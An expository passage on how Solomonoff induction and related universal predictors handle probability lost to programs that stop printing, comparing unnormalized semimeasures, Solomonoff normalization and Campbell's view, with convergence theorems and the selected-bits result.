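# How universal predictors should treat probability lost to hypotheses that never finish

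## Where the missing probability comes from

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats data as a sequence of symbols and predicts the next symbol by running, in principle, every possible computer program at once. It discards programs whose output disagrees with the data and bases its prediction on what the remaining programs print next, giving more weight to shorter ones. It is called "universal" because it eventually learns any pattern that a computer could generate. No computer can run it exactly, so people study it as an ideal and build approximations to it.

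Some programs match the data so far and then never print another symbol, because they have halted or entered an endless loop. The predictor still assigns these programs some probability, but they predict no next symbol, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. One can leave the missing probability unassigned, assign it to particular symbols, or rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to one. This choice can change what the predictor learns and what an agent relying on it does.

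### Prediction by a weighted mixture

Take a sequence of 0s and 1s that arrives one bit at a time. A hypothesis ν gives each finite string x a number ν(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. A deterministic program is a hypothesis too: it gives probability one to everything it prints and zero to the rest. Given a list of hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, … and positive weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to at most one, the mixture is

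ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

and its probability for the symbol a after the history x is ξ(xa)/ξ(x).

The same prediction is a weighted average of the individual hypotheses' predictions, with weights that change as data come in. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) writes out how Bayes' rule updates the weights. After each symbol, the rule multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. If there are only two hypotheses, with equal weights, and one gave the observed symbol probability 0.9 while the other gave it 0.3, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

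A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) for every hypothesis and every string. This property, called dominance, means that the mixture gives each string at least a fixed positive fraction, wᵢ, of the probability that hypothesis i gives it. The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the symbol that actually appeared. Dominance therefore guarantees that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ wᵢ bits, on any sequence of any length.

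The weights usually come from the prefix Kolmogorov complexity, K. The K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that describes it. A program is self-delimiting if the machine can tell where it ends without a separate end marker. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, gives each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)). A hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe can then beat the mixture by at most 100 bits in total, even over a billion symbols.

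### Machines that print and never retract

The natural candidates for the list of hypotheses are the computable measures. A measure is an ordinary probability distribution over infinite sequences. The empty string has probability one, and the probability of x always equals the probability of x0 plus that of x1. There are only countably many computable measures, so a mixture of them all exists, and it can learn any of them because it dominates each one.

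That mixture is not computable, for a reason that goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, an algorithm can generate a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives probability one half or less. The predictor never converges on this sequence, so any predictor that learns all computable sequences must be uncomputable.

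Solomonoff, and then Leonid Levin, who put the theory on a rigorous footing around 1970, settled for something weaker than computability. Their construction rests on monotone machines. A monotone machine reads a stream of input bits and prints output symbols one by one, and it can never retract a symbol once printed. A universal monotone machine U can imitate every other monotone machine when its input starts with the right code. Now feed U with fair coin flips. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x:

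M(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over the minimal programs p that make U print x, possibly followed by more,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. A minimal program is one that no longer yields x if its last bit is missing.

This M is also a weighted mixture. Every program for U that prints anything consists of a code for some machine followed by input for that machine, so the sum splits into one part for each machine, with a weight set by the length of its code. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the coin-flip and mixture constructions yield the same class of predictors, apart from the value at the empty string.

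One can approximate M from below. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never decreases, and its limit is M(x), but the procedure never shows how far the total is from that limit. Functions that can be approximated from below in this way are called lower semicomputable.

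M is not a measure, because a monotone machine may print x and then nothing more, whatever further input it receives. Programs that do this count towards M(x) but towards neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x). An assignment of probabilities that permits such a shortfall is called a semimeasure. *Universal Semimeasures* (Hay, 2007) gives a simple example that doesn't involve a universal machine. Before each symbol, a process flips two coins. It writes 0 if the first shows zero, writes 1 if both show one, and otherwise stops for good. After any history, the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that the process stops.

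Let L be the unassigned probability at a history, which is one minus the sum of the next-symbol probabilities. In Hay's example, L is 1/4 everywhere. Some authors measure this shortfall, often called "semimeasure loss", before dividing by the probability of the history. Campbell's *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (2013) gives an example in which the string 010 has probability 0.6, 0100 has 0.3 and 0101 has 0.1. The shortfall is 0.2 before dividing by the history's probability of 0.6, so L is one third.

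For M the shortfall is positive at every history. Wood and colleagues prove this by turning each program into a copy that stops early. A short routine q reads a number n, runs whatever program follows, and halts as soon as that program has output n symbols. Putting q and a shortest code for the length of x in front of any program whose output begins with x gives a program that prints exactly x and halts. The extra bits multiply the program's weight by 2^(−|q|) times 2^(−K(length of x)), so L is at least a constant times 2^(−K(length of x)). This bound is higher at lengths with a short description, such as a power of two, than at irregular lengths of similar size.

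### Why the silent programs stay in

No algorithm can test every program before it enters the mixture to see whether it will keep printing, because such a test would solve the halting problem. For example, a program might print the history so far, run an unrelated computation, and then print zeros forever if that computation finishes. The program prints again only if the computation finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for all computations.

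The mixture needs only a list of the programs that define measures, in any order, and not a test that decides whether a given program defines one. Some sets can be listed even though no such test exists for them. For example, we can list all programs that halt by running every program in parallel and writing each one down when it stops. But no algorithm can list all the computable measures, and *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) gives a short proof. Suppose an algorithm lists them as μ₁, μ₂, and so on. Build a sequence whose i-th bit is 0 if μᵢ gives 0 a probability below one half after the earlier bits, and 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable, so the measure that predicts it with certainty is also computable and must appear on the list, say at place i. But μᵢ gives the i-th bit a probability of at most one half, which is a contradiction.

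Admitting measures that can only be approximated from below does not help either because, as Hutter points out, every lower semicomputable measure is already computable. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to one, so lower bounds on all but one of them give an upper bound on the remaining one. Its upper and lower bounds converge, so its probability can be computed to any desired precision. This argument fails if some probability may be missing, because the total is then no longer known to be exactly one.

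An algorithm can list the lower semicomputable semimeasures, because each one is, apart from its value at the empty string, the output distribution of some monotone machine, and an algorithm can list the codes of all monotone machines. The construction that ruled out a list of measures fails here because step i requires waiting to see whether a probability rises above one half, and the wait may never end. The list is therefore possible partly because programs can stop producing output. The mixture over the list is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and it dominates every member of the class. Hutter compared seven classes of measures and semimeasures at different levels of computability. He found that the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest of the seven that any predictor can dominate while remaining approximable, even if its approximations may rise and fall before they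 settle.

According to Gács (2000), in *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy*, computable measures were general enough for the purpose, but semimeasures were introduced to obtain a universal member, which the class of computable measures lacks. The step resembles extending functions with a value everywhere to partial functions, which may lack a value at some inputs, for the same reason. Sterkenburg doubts that the move is worthwhile, because anyone prepared to give up computability altogether could mix just the computable measures and get a universal predictor with no missing probability to explain.

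### Three programs and a missing half

A toy example shows how much the possible answers can differ. Three deterministic programs have reproduced all the data so far. Program A has posterior weight 0.3 and prints 0 next. Program B has weight 0.2, prints 1 next and keeps printing forever. Program C has weight 0.5 and never prints again.

| Rule | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
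| Leave the gap unassigned | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Solomonoff normalization | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Completion | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.2 | 0 |
| Measure mixture, if A stops after its next bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is just the mixture, with L = 0.5. Solomonoff normalization divides both probabilities by their sum, here 0.5, and does the same at every later step. This keeps the ratio of 3 to 2 between the symbols.

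A completion assigns C's half of the probability to the next symbols 0 and 1. It can give all of it to one symbol or split it in any proportion, so the probability of 0 can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Nothing in the three programs favours one split over another, so a completion needs an outside rule to choose one. One option is a reflective oracle, which settles the open cases for all programs together.

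The last row shows the measure mixture, which keeps only programs that print infinitely many symbols. Leike and Hutter define it as the limit, as n grows, of the total probability of all continuations of length n. Each program with finite output eventually drops out of this total. Suppose A prints its 0 and then stops. The measure mixture discards A along with C, even though A predicts the next bit. Only B remains, so the next bit is 1 with probability one. If A printed forever, the measure mixture would agree with normalization at 0.6 and 0.4, so the two rules differ in how they treat programs that print the next bit but later stop.

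Suppose the next bit is 0. The log loss is about 1.74 bits with the gap left open and 0.74 bits after normalization. For a completion it lies between 0.32 and 1.74 bits, and for the measure mixture it is infinite. The full mixture M avoids infinite loss because, for any given continuation, some program that never stops prints it. Normalization always gives a lower loss than leaving the gap open, by −log₂(1 − L), which is one bit when L is one half. The question for prediction is whether such differences fade or persist as data accumulate, and on what kinds of sequence.

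The choice also affects action. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the next symbol is 0. If the gap is left unassigned and pays nothing, the ticket's expected profit is −0.1. Normalization raises it to +0.2, and a completion can put it anywhere from −0.1 to +0.4, so the same evidence can support either buying the ticket or refusing it. AIXI, the universal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, faces this problem at every step because it chooses actions by their expected reward under an interactive version of M.

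Missing probability also affects how easily a program can manipulate the predictor's user. A universal predictor gives some weight to programs the user would never have chosen, and one of these could match all past data yet be designed to sway a particular decision. Suppose the user acts on 0 whenever its probability is above one half. Program A, with 0.3 of the weight, reaches that threshold under normalization but not if the missing probability is left unassigned. Under a completion, the outcome depends on how C's half is assigned. The rule for missing probability therefore partly determines how much weight a manipulative program needs, and whether it gains influence when other programs fail to make a prediction.

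### Two readings of the gap

The missing half in the example can be interpreted as the probability that the sequence ends here, though the mathematics so far does not require this interpretation. Campbell pictures a black box of unknown origin that stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. It may stamp a 0 next, stamp a 1, or never stamp anything again, and the same three outcomes are possible for the reference machine U. On this view, a predictor for the box should include all three outcomes from the start. C is then an ordinary hypothesis that predicts with certainty that the sequence ends, and L is the probability of that event.

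Hay proved that every semimeasure that gives the empty string probability one corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over the set of all finite and infinite sequences. The shortfall at x, before dividing by the probability of x, is the probability that the whole sequence is x. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adopts the same interpretation, under which a semimeasure is a measure exactly when the sequence is infinite with probability one.

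On the other reading, the gap marks a hypothesis that makes no further prediction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) present both readings in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The mixture can be a practical way to pool many predictors without assuming that any of them is true. In that case, C has predicted well so far and has run out of predictions. Wyeth says informally in the post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* that the end of a program's output need not represent the end of the universe. L then measures how much of the predictor's weight is on hypotheses that make no prediction about the next symbol, and it is not the probability of any event.

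Both readings allow the same Bayesian update. If another bit arrives, C drops to weight zero, either because it wrongly predicted an ending or because it made no prediction. The readings differ when an agent must act before that bit arrives. Wyeth and Hutter note that if the sequence may end, the agent needs a value for histories that stop. If C merely makes no prediction, the agent must either renormalize or decide using a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them.

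## Solomonoff's normalization and the convergence theorem, 1964 to 1978

Solomonoff's 1964 papers contained several predictors. As Sterkenburg points out, one was a mixture over the computable measures, which has no missing probability, and Solomonoff already noted that it was not computable. Another was the coin-flip construction that gives M. Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* summarizes a 1967 report that found four of his early theories effectively equivalent, though they differed in rigour.

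Levin counted the finite output of a program that stops printing as one of the possible outcomes. Solomonoff instead assumed that the sequence continues, and rescaled the probabilities of the possible next symbols.

### Levin's measure on finite and infinite sequences

In *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts* (1970), Zvonkin and Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, start from a "process", which is essentially a monotone machine. When a process receives random input drawn from a computable measure, its output has a probability distribution, which they call a semi-computable measure. Because a process may stall and leave its output finite, they define this distribution on the set of all finite and infinite sequences. No probability is missing on that set, because the shortfall at x is the probability that the output is exactly x, as in Hay's theorem.

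Zvonkin and Levin prove that these distributions are exactly the lower semicomputable ones, and that one of them dominates all the others. No computable measure dominates all the other computable measures, which they give as "one of the reasons for introducing the concept of a semi-computable measure". They also say that the universal distribution matches the intuitive idea of an "a priori probability", the probability to use when we know nothing about the source. But they warn that it is hard to use as a foundation for statistics because it is uncomputable.

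### Solomonoff's rescaling

Solomonoff wanted probabilities for the next symbol of a sequence that goes on. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), describes the programs that fall silent as codes that "do not result in useful output", and removes their effect with a recursive rule. The empty string gets probability one, and for each symbol a,

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

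The denominator equals M(x) times 1 − L, where L is the unassigned probability after x. Each new symbol therefore multiplies the ratio of M_norm to M by 1/(1 − L). If M also gives the empty string probability one, then after n symbols

M_norm(x)/M(x) = 1/(1 − L₁) · 1/(1 − L₂) · … · 1/(1 − Lₙ),

where Lₜ is the unassigned probability just before symbol t. With losses of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the factors are 2, 1.33 and 1.14, and their product is about 3.05. A string with M(x) = 0.1 then has M_norm(x) of about 0.305, which lowers the total log loss by 1.6 bits.

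The abstract of another 2008 paper by Solomonoff describes the same rule as a sampling procedure. The machine reads random bits until its output matches x, then reads more until it prints another symbol. The relative probabilities that this symbol is 0 or 1 give the normalized prediction. Runs in which the machine never prints another symbol count for neither, so M_norm(a|x) is the probability that the next symbol is a, given that the machine prints one.

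Solomonoff acknowledged other ways to normalize but wrote that he preferred this one because it makes the ratio M_norm(x)/M(x) as large as possible for all x, and a larger ratio gives a smaller upper bound on the prediction error. The claim is true for one symbol at a time, because given the history, no other choice of next-symbol probabilities raises the smaller of the two ratios above 1/(1 − L). It can fail over several symbols. Suppose that M(0) = M(1) = 0.5, M(00) = 0.5, M(10) = 0.1, and the other two-symbol strings have probability zero. Step-by-step normalization gives 00 and 10 probability 0.5 each, which is 1 and 5 times their original values. Dividing both original values by their total of 0.6 instead makes both ratios 1.67, which improves the worst case. As the strings get longer, this second method approaches the measure mixture, rescaled to start at one.

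According to its abstract, the 1978 paper also defines the entropy of a string as −log₂ M_norm. The entropy of a pair then exactly equals the entropy of its first part plus the conditional entropy of the second, whereas Gregory Chaitin's definition leaves an error term. This is a weak argument for normalizing, because −log₂ M has the same property if the conditional probability is defined as M(xy)/M(x).

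Unlike M, M_norm is not lower semicomputable. If it were, it would also be computable, by Hutter's argument about measures. But M_norm is at least as large as M on every string, so it dominates every computable measure, and no computable measure can do that. Normalization does not preserve lower semicomputability because the normalized probability of 0 goes up when the running estimate of M(x0) rises, but goes down when the estimate of M(x1) rises.

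### Rescaling each hypothesis before mixing

One could also rescale each hypothesis separately before mixing them. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights, and neither changes its prediction from step to step. Hypothesis A assigns probability 0.8 to the symbol 0 and 0.2 to the symbol 1. Hypothesis B assigns 0.1 to each symbol and leaves 0.8 unassigned. The mixture assigns 0.45 to the symbol 0 and 0.15 to the symbol 1, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after normalization. If we rescale B first, it assigns 0.5 to each symbol, and the mixture assigns 0.65 and 0.35.

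The difference grows as data arrive, because the hypotheses' weights change at different rates.

| What is rescaled | First prediction for 0 | Weight of A relative to B after one 0 | After ten 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole mixture | 0.75 | 8 to 1 | about a billion to 1 |
| Each hypothesis | 0.65 | 1.6 to 1 | about 110 to 1 |

When we rescale the whole mixture, B still loses weight for the probability it left unassigned. That is fair if B was predicting that the sequence would probably end, since it was then wrong ten times in a row. The penalty is harder to justify if the unassigned probability was not a prediction of anything. Rescaling each hypothesis separately removes the penalty, so B gains or loses weight only for how it divided probability between 0 and 1.

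Rescaling each hypothesis fails when a program stops for certain, because both next-symbol probabilities are zero. The program can stay in the mixture only if another rule supplies its predictions, such as one half for each symbol. Whatever the rule, the rescaled hypothesis gives every string at least as much probability as the original did, so the new mixture is at least as large as the old one and dominates everything the old one dominated. The convergence theorem relies only on dominance, so it applies to both methods and gives no reason to prefer one.

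### The convergence theorem

The theorem bounds M's prediction error when a computable measure μ generates the sequence. The error at each step is the sum, over all possible next symbols, of the squared difference between M's probability and μ's probability. The expected total error over the infinite sequence is at most K(μ) ln 2.

If M is the mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)), dominance gives M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), so ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2 for every string x. Other versions of M add a constant to this bound.

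Next, write this logarithm as a sum with one term for each symbol, ln(μ(a|x)/M(a|x)), and take the expected value under μ. The expected value of each term, given the history, is the relative entropy

d = μ(0|x) ln(μ(0|x)/M(0|x)) + μ(1|x) ln(μ(1|x)/M(1|x)).

The relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two predictions agree. The expected sum of these relative entropies is at most K(μ) ln 2, however long the sequence.

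Finally, d is at least as large as the sum of the squared differences, which proves the bound.

If we count only the error in the probability of 0, the bound is half as large, which is the form Solomonoff published. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, this bound is about 35. The expected number of positions in an infinite sequence where M's probability of 0 is off by 0.1 or more is then at most about 3,500. Solomonoff concluded that the errors must shrink faster than 1/n, but this is true only in an average sense, because a finite total still allows occasional large errors late in the sequence.

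Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, strengthened the result by measuring error with the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The expected total is also at most K(μ) ln 2, and the probability that the actual total exceeds this bound by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For c = 20, that is about one in 22,000.

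Solomonoff's 1978 theorem was for the normalized predictor, and he credits Péter Gács with the proof for M itself. The proof also shows what happens to the missing probability. Since M(a|x) equals M_norm(a|x) times 1 − L, the relative entropy at each step splits into two parts:

d = (relative entropy between μ and M_norm) + ln(1/(1 − L)).

Both parts are non-negative, and their combined expected total is at most K(μ) ln 2. Since ln(1/(1 − L)) is at least L, the expected sum of all the unassigned probabilities is also at most K(μ) ln 2. Solomonoff proved this bound in his 2008 paper on "undefined" output. The sum is therefore finite with probability one, so L tends to zero along the sequence. The normalized and unnormalized probabilities of a symbol differ by L times the normalized one, so their difference also tends to zero.

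### How much normalization can gain

The total gain from normalizing, measured by log loss, is the logarithm of M_norm(x)/M(x). It is never negative, and the split above shows that its expected value is at most K(μ) bits. A short derivation also bounds the gain on individual runs.

Consider the ratio Z = M_norm(x)/μ(x) as the sequence grows. It starts at one and is never negative. If μ generates the symbols, the expected value of Z after the next symbol is at most its current value, so Z is a nonnegative supermartingale. It behaves like the capital of a gambler whose bets are fair or worse. By an inequality that goes back to Jean Ville's work in the 1930s, such a gambler ever multiplies the starting capital by C with probability at most 1/C. Now write

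ln(M_norm(x)/M(x)) = ln(M_norm(x)/μ(x)) + ln(μ(x)/M(x)).

The last term is at most K(μ) ln 2 by dominance, so the gain can exceed K(μ) ln 2 + ln C only if Z exceeds C. The probability that Z ever exceeds C is at most 1/C.

For a source with a 100-bit description, the probability that normalization ever saves more than 110 bits is below one in a thousand, however long the sequence. If the source is deterministic, the saving is at most K(μ) bits, because M_norm(x) is at most one and M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)).

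This limits Solomonoff's main argument for normalizing. He wrote that the error bound for M is "much larger" than the one for M_norm, and that the normalized predictions can therefore converge much more rapidly. Normalization does lower the bound, but by no more than the bound's original value. For the 100-bit source, it can lower the bound on the total squared error in the probability of 0 by at most 35. This may matter early on, when data are scarce, but it doesn't strengthen the long-run guarantee.

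The theorem also allows large relative errors on rare events. Hutter and Muchnik consider a source that prints a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), and a 0 otherwise. The source prints zeros forever with probability about 0.45. When it does, M's probability for a 1 is of order 2^(−K(n)), which is at least of order 1/n². M therefore overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n, although the difference between the two probabilities still tends to zero, as the theorem requires. Normalization does not correct the overestimate, because it multiplies M's probability by 1/(1 − L), which tends to one.

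For rare events, though, it can matter which outcome receives the missing probability. By Wood and colleagues' lower bound, L on this run is also at least of order 2^(−K(n)), the same order as M's probability for a 1. Assigning the gap to 1 would therefore raise the probability of a 1 by at least some fixed percentage at every step, which would matter to someone insuring against that event.

### Random sequences on which M fails

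Convergence with probability one allows M to fail on a set of sequences with total probability zero. Hutter and Muchnik show that, for some universal semimeasures, this set includes at least one sequence that is random for μ. Under Per Martin-Löf's definition, a sequence is random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test, such as having the right long-run frequencies. Levin gave an equivalent condition, that M(x) never exceeds some fixed multiple of μ(x) along the sequence. Since M itself can define randomness, it would be natural for M to converge on all random sequences, and a proof of this appeared in print, but Hutter and Muchnik report that the proof was wrong.

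Their source is a fair coin, so μ gives each string of length n probability 2^(−n). They build a sequence α one symbol at a time. The nth symbol is 0 if M gives the resulting string of length n probability at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. M then never exceeds μ along α, so α is random. They also construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure q whose ratio to μ keeps switching between 1/2 and 1 along α. The average M′ = (M + q)/2 is universal too, because it is at least half of M everywhere.

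The predictions of M and M′ cannot both converge to one half on α. For example, if M/μ stays close to one on α, M′ gives the next symbol probability about 2/3 when q's ratio rises from 1/2 to 1, and about 3/8 when the ratio falls back. These errors occur at a fixed fraction of all positions, although the correct value is always one half. Hutter and Muchnik add a second proof that constructs a failing predictor explicitly.

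Normalizing M′ would not cure this failure. Rescaling can only increase a symbol's probability, so the predictions of 2/3 stay at least that high.

Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other universal semimeasure converges on every random sequence. They found that a suitably weighted mixture of the computable measures does. Solomonoff had considered this type of predictor in 1964 and found it uncomputable. They also built a lower semicomputable predictor that converges on every random sequence by mixing only semimeasures that are nearly measures, but it is not universal.

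### Campbell's case for keeping the gap

Levin's side had a technical reason not to normalize M. Campbell argues that the unnormalized M is also the better predictor, and that its missing probability is a "feature" and not a "bug". He gives four reasons for predicting the end of the sequence as a third outcome with probability L.

His main argument for M is that it covers more possible sources. If the true source can stop, a good predictor should learn the probability of stopping. M can do this, but M_norm gives every ending probability zero. A universal machine also imitates the way other machines stop, so M gives every possible ending at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. If we treat the end as a third symbol that repeats forever, the convergence theorem applies to all three probabilities.

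This advantage concerns only endings. On ordinary strings of 0s and 1s, M_norm is at least as large as M, so it dominates every semimeasure that M dominates. Conditioning M on the arrival of another symbol also gives the same predictions as M_norm, because M(0|x)/(1 − L) equals M_norm(0|x). Someone who uses Campbell's method and learns at each step that another symbol is coming will therefore make Solomonoff's predictions.

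Campbell accepts a predictor with only two outcomes if we know from the start that the source never stops. But conditioning M on the sequence being infinite gives the rescaled measure mixture, not M_norm. M_norm suits someone who learns at each step only that there will be one more symbol.

Campbell argues on practical grounds that no real process is certain to run forever, if only because the universe is likely to end in heat death or collapse. He borrows an example from the statistician Chris Wallace, in which a process prints data about every stable isotope in order of atomic weight and stops after lead-208. A good predictor should be able to predict the stop. This is a strong argument for predicting endings when the user cares whether the sequence ends, but a weaker one when the user only wants to know which symbol comes next, assuming there is one, as in a bet that is cancelled if the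 sequence ends.

He also finds his version simpler, because it treats a program that stops like any other hypothesis and needs no separate rule to remove it. Solomonoff used a different standard, writing in the abstract of a 1997 paper that the main question about such methods is "Do they work?" By that test, normalization has a small but certain advantage whenever the sequence continues, since it lowers the log loss at every step. If the sequence ends and the end counts as an outcome, M_norm's log loss is infinite.

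Campbell's remaining objections are technical. He notes that there are several rival ways to normalize and no compelling reason to choose one, as the examples above show. He also objects that M_norm is not lower semicomputable, but his own predictor has the same defect for endings, though not for strings of 0s and 1s. The probability that the sequence ends after x is M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1), and its estimate can rise or fall as the estimates of the three terms improve. No algorithm can approximate the probabilities of all three outcomes (0, 1 and an ending) from below, since M would then be computable.

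The last objection, from the logician Robert Solovay, is that every way of normalizing changes the relative probabilities by an unbounded factor on some sequence. Campbell compares this with Solomonoff's 2008 bound on the missing probability. That bound and the supermartingale argument show that, for Solomonoff's rule, no such sequence is computable, and the set of such sequences has probability zero under every computable measure. The factor can grow without limit only on data that no computable measure describes well, such as a sequence that follows a rule on some of its bits and is unrestricted on the rest.

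## Sequences with a rule on only some bits, 2011

The convergence theorem assumes that a computable measure generates the whole sequence. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) asked what happens if only some bits follow a pattern. In the simplest case, every even bit copies the odd bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, and the odd bits are arbitrary. People quickly learn to predict the even bits, but nobody knew whether M does.

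Two years later, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) showed in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that M_norm learns to predict the even bits of every such sequence, while M fails to do so for some of them. As far as they knew, every earlier result about universal prediction held with or without normalization.

The same problem arises in online classification, where a learner sees an input, such as an image of a character, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label. The inputs and labels alternate in a single sequence. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable distribution describes the images. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule should be easy to learn, but any realistic distribution over films would be very complex.

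Dominance alone does not ensure that M predicts the even bits well, because it only limits M's total log loss. One computable hypothesis copies the even bits and gives each odd bit probability one half, so M dominates it. But M could do much better than one half on the odd bits and then lose as much on the even bits as it gained on the odd bits.

A better comparison would be a hypothesis that uses M's own predictions for the odd bits and copies the even ones. If M dominated it, M's total log loss on the even bits could not exceed a fixed limit. But M's prediction for a symbol is the ratio M(xa)/M(x), which falls when the estimate of M(x) rises. The hypothesis therefore need not be lower semicomputable, and M need not dominate it.

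### Why M_norm learns the rule

Lattimore and colleagues represent a rule by a computable function f that, given any history, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. A sequence obeys the rule if every prediction f makes along it is correct. They prove that if f makes infinitely many predictions along such a sequence, the probability M_norm assigns to the correct bit tends to one at the predicted positions.

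Take a history h that obeys the rule. Let r be the bit that the rule predicts next, and s the other bit. M_norm's probability for the wrong bit is

M_norm(s|h) = M(hs) / (M(hr) + M(hs)),

which is at most M(hs)/M(hr). The proof shows that this ratio tends to zero.

The programs that count towards M(hs) obey the rule throughout h and then break it. If we run every program and cut off its output immediately after the first violation, the cut outputs for the copying rule are 01 and 10, then 0001, 0010, 1101 and 1110, and so on. Each string ends at its first violation, so none is the beginning of another. They are therefore mutually exclusive outcomes, and their probabilities under M add up to at most one.

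The minimal programs for these strings also form a prefix-free set, meaning that none is the beginning of another. They can therefore serve as self-delimiting programs, the kind used to define K, so M(hs) is at most a constant times 2^(−K(hs)).

For most strings there is no such limit. A program that prints zeros forever counts towards M for every string of zeros, so M stays above a positive constant as the string gets longer, while 2^(−K) tends to zero.

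A short program can turn hs into hr by flipping the last bit, so K(hs) and K(hr) differ by at most a constant. For some constant C,

M_norm(s|h) ≤ C · 2^(−K(hr)) / M(hr).

The numerator is roughly the probability that a random self-delimiting program prints exactly hr and halts. The denominator also counts programs that print hr and continue. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010 that the ratio of 2^(−K(x)) to M(x) tends to zero along every infinite sequence. Their result completes the proof.

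They never published that result. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes…*, describe it from a copy that Miller gave them. Bauwens and Kuznetsov found no public proof, but their own work provides one by showing that the squares of these ratios have a finite sum along every sequence, so the ratios tend to zero.

The theorem guarantees that M_norm's errors eventually fade on any one sequence, but it gives no bound on how long this takes, and no single length is enough for all sequences. Suppose a sequence starts with n pairs of zeros, and the next odd bit is a 1. M gives this start a probability of order 2^(−K(n)). If a 0 follows, which breaks the rule, the probability is still of that order, because a program that encodes n can print that string too. M_norm therefore gives the violation at least some fixed positive probability, however large n is.

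### Rules that are undefined on some histories

The proof needs an algorithm that finds the first violation, so f must give an answer, even if only "no prediction", for every history. Lattimore and colleagues relax this condition slightly by requiring an answer only at every point along the actual sequence. The modified proof cuts off a program's output only after f has finished computing at every earlier position and there was no violation at any of them.

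This covers a sequence of halting self-delimiting programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. The rule predicts that bit by running the program. It would run forever on a program that never halts, but the sequence contains none.

The argument fails if the rule runs forever on the bits it doesn't predict. For example, in a sequence whose ith bit is 1 if the ith program halts and 0 otherwise, a rule can run the ith program and predict 1 if it halts. This rule correctly predicts every 1, but it runs forever at every 0.

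With such a rule, we may find a violation at bit 50 and cut the output there. Much later, the computation for bit 20 may finish and reveal an earlier violation. The same program then counts towards several strings, and the probabilities can add up to more than one. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false for such rules. The later bounds of Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not settle the question, because they apply only when an algorithm can decide whether a string obeys the rule.

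### Strings after which M predicts almost nothing

Without normalization, M's probability for the wrong bit, M(hs)/M(h), also tends to zero, because it is no larger than M(hs)/M(hr). But M's probability for the correct bit need not tend to one, since some probability can remain unassigned.

To prove this, Lattimore and colleagues first build strings after which nearly all the probability is unassigned. They choose a number n, start with the empty string z, and approximate M from below. Whenever the estimate of M(z0) or M(z1) rises above 2^(−n), they add the other bit to z. Each step moves away from a branch with probability above 2^(−n), so there are fewer than 2^n steps. After the last step, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^(−n).

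M(z) is much larger. A program with n built in can carry out this construction and print z one bit at a time, so M(z) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Since K(n) is at most 2 log₂ n plus a constant, M(z) is at least of order 1/n². The probabilities of the two next bits therefore add up to at most a constant times n²/2^n. If M(z) is exactly 1/n², their sum is at most 0.2 for n = 10 and 0.0008 for n = 20.

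The unassigned probability L after z is thus close to one. The program that prints z never halts. It keeps improving its estimates, but none ever passes the threshold.

An infinite sequence can contain such strings one after another. Suppose it starts with x, and we want to add a new string z. Two short constructions limit how much x can change M's predictions after z:

- Printing x before running a program for z turns it into a program for xz. M(xz) is therefore at least a constant times 2^(−K(x)) · M(z).
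- Deleting the first symbols from the output of a program for xzb leaves zb, where b is the next bit. The deletion requires only the length of x, so M(xzb) is at most a constant times 2^(K(length of x)) · M(zb).

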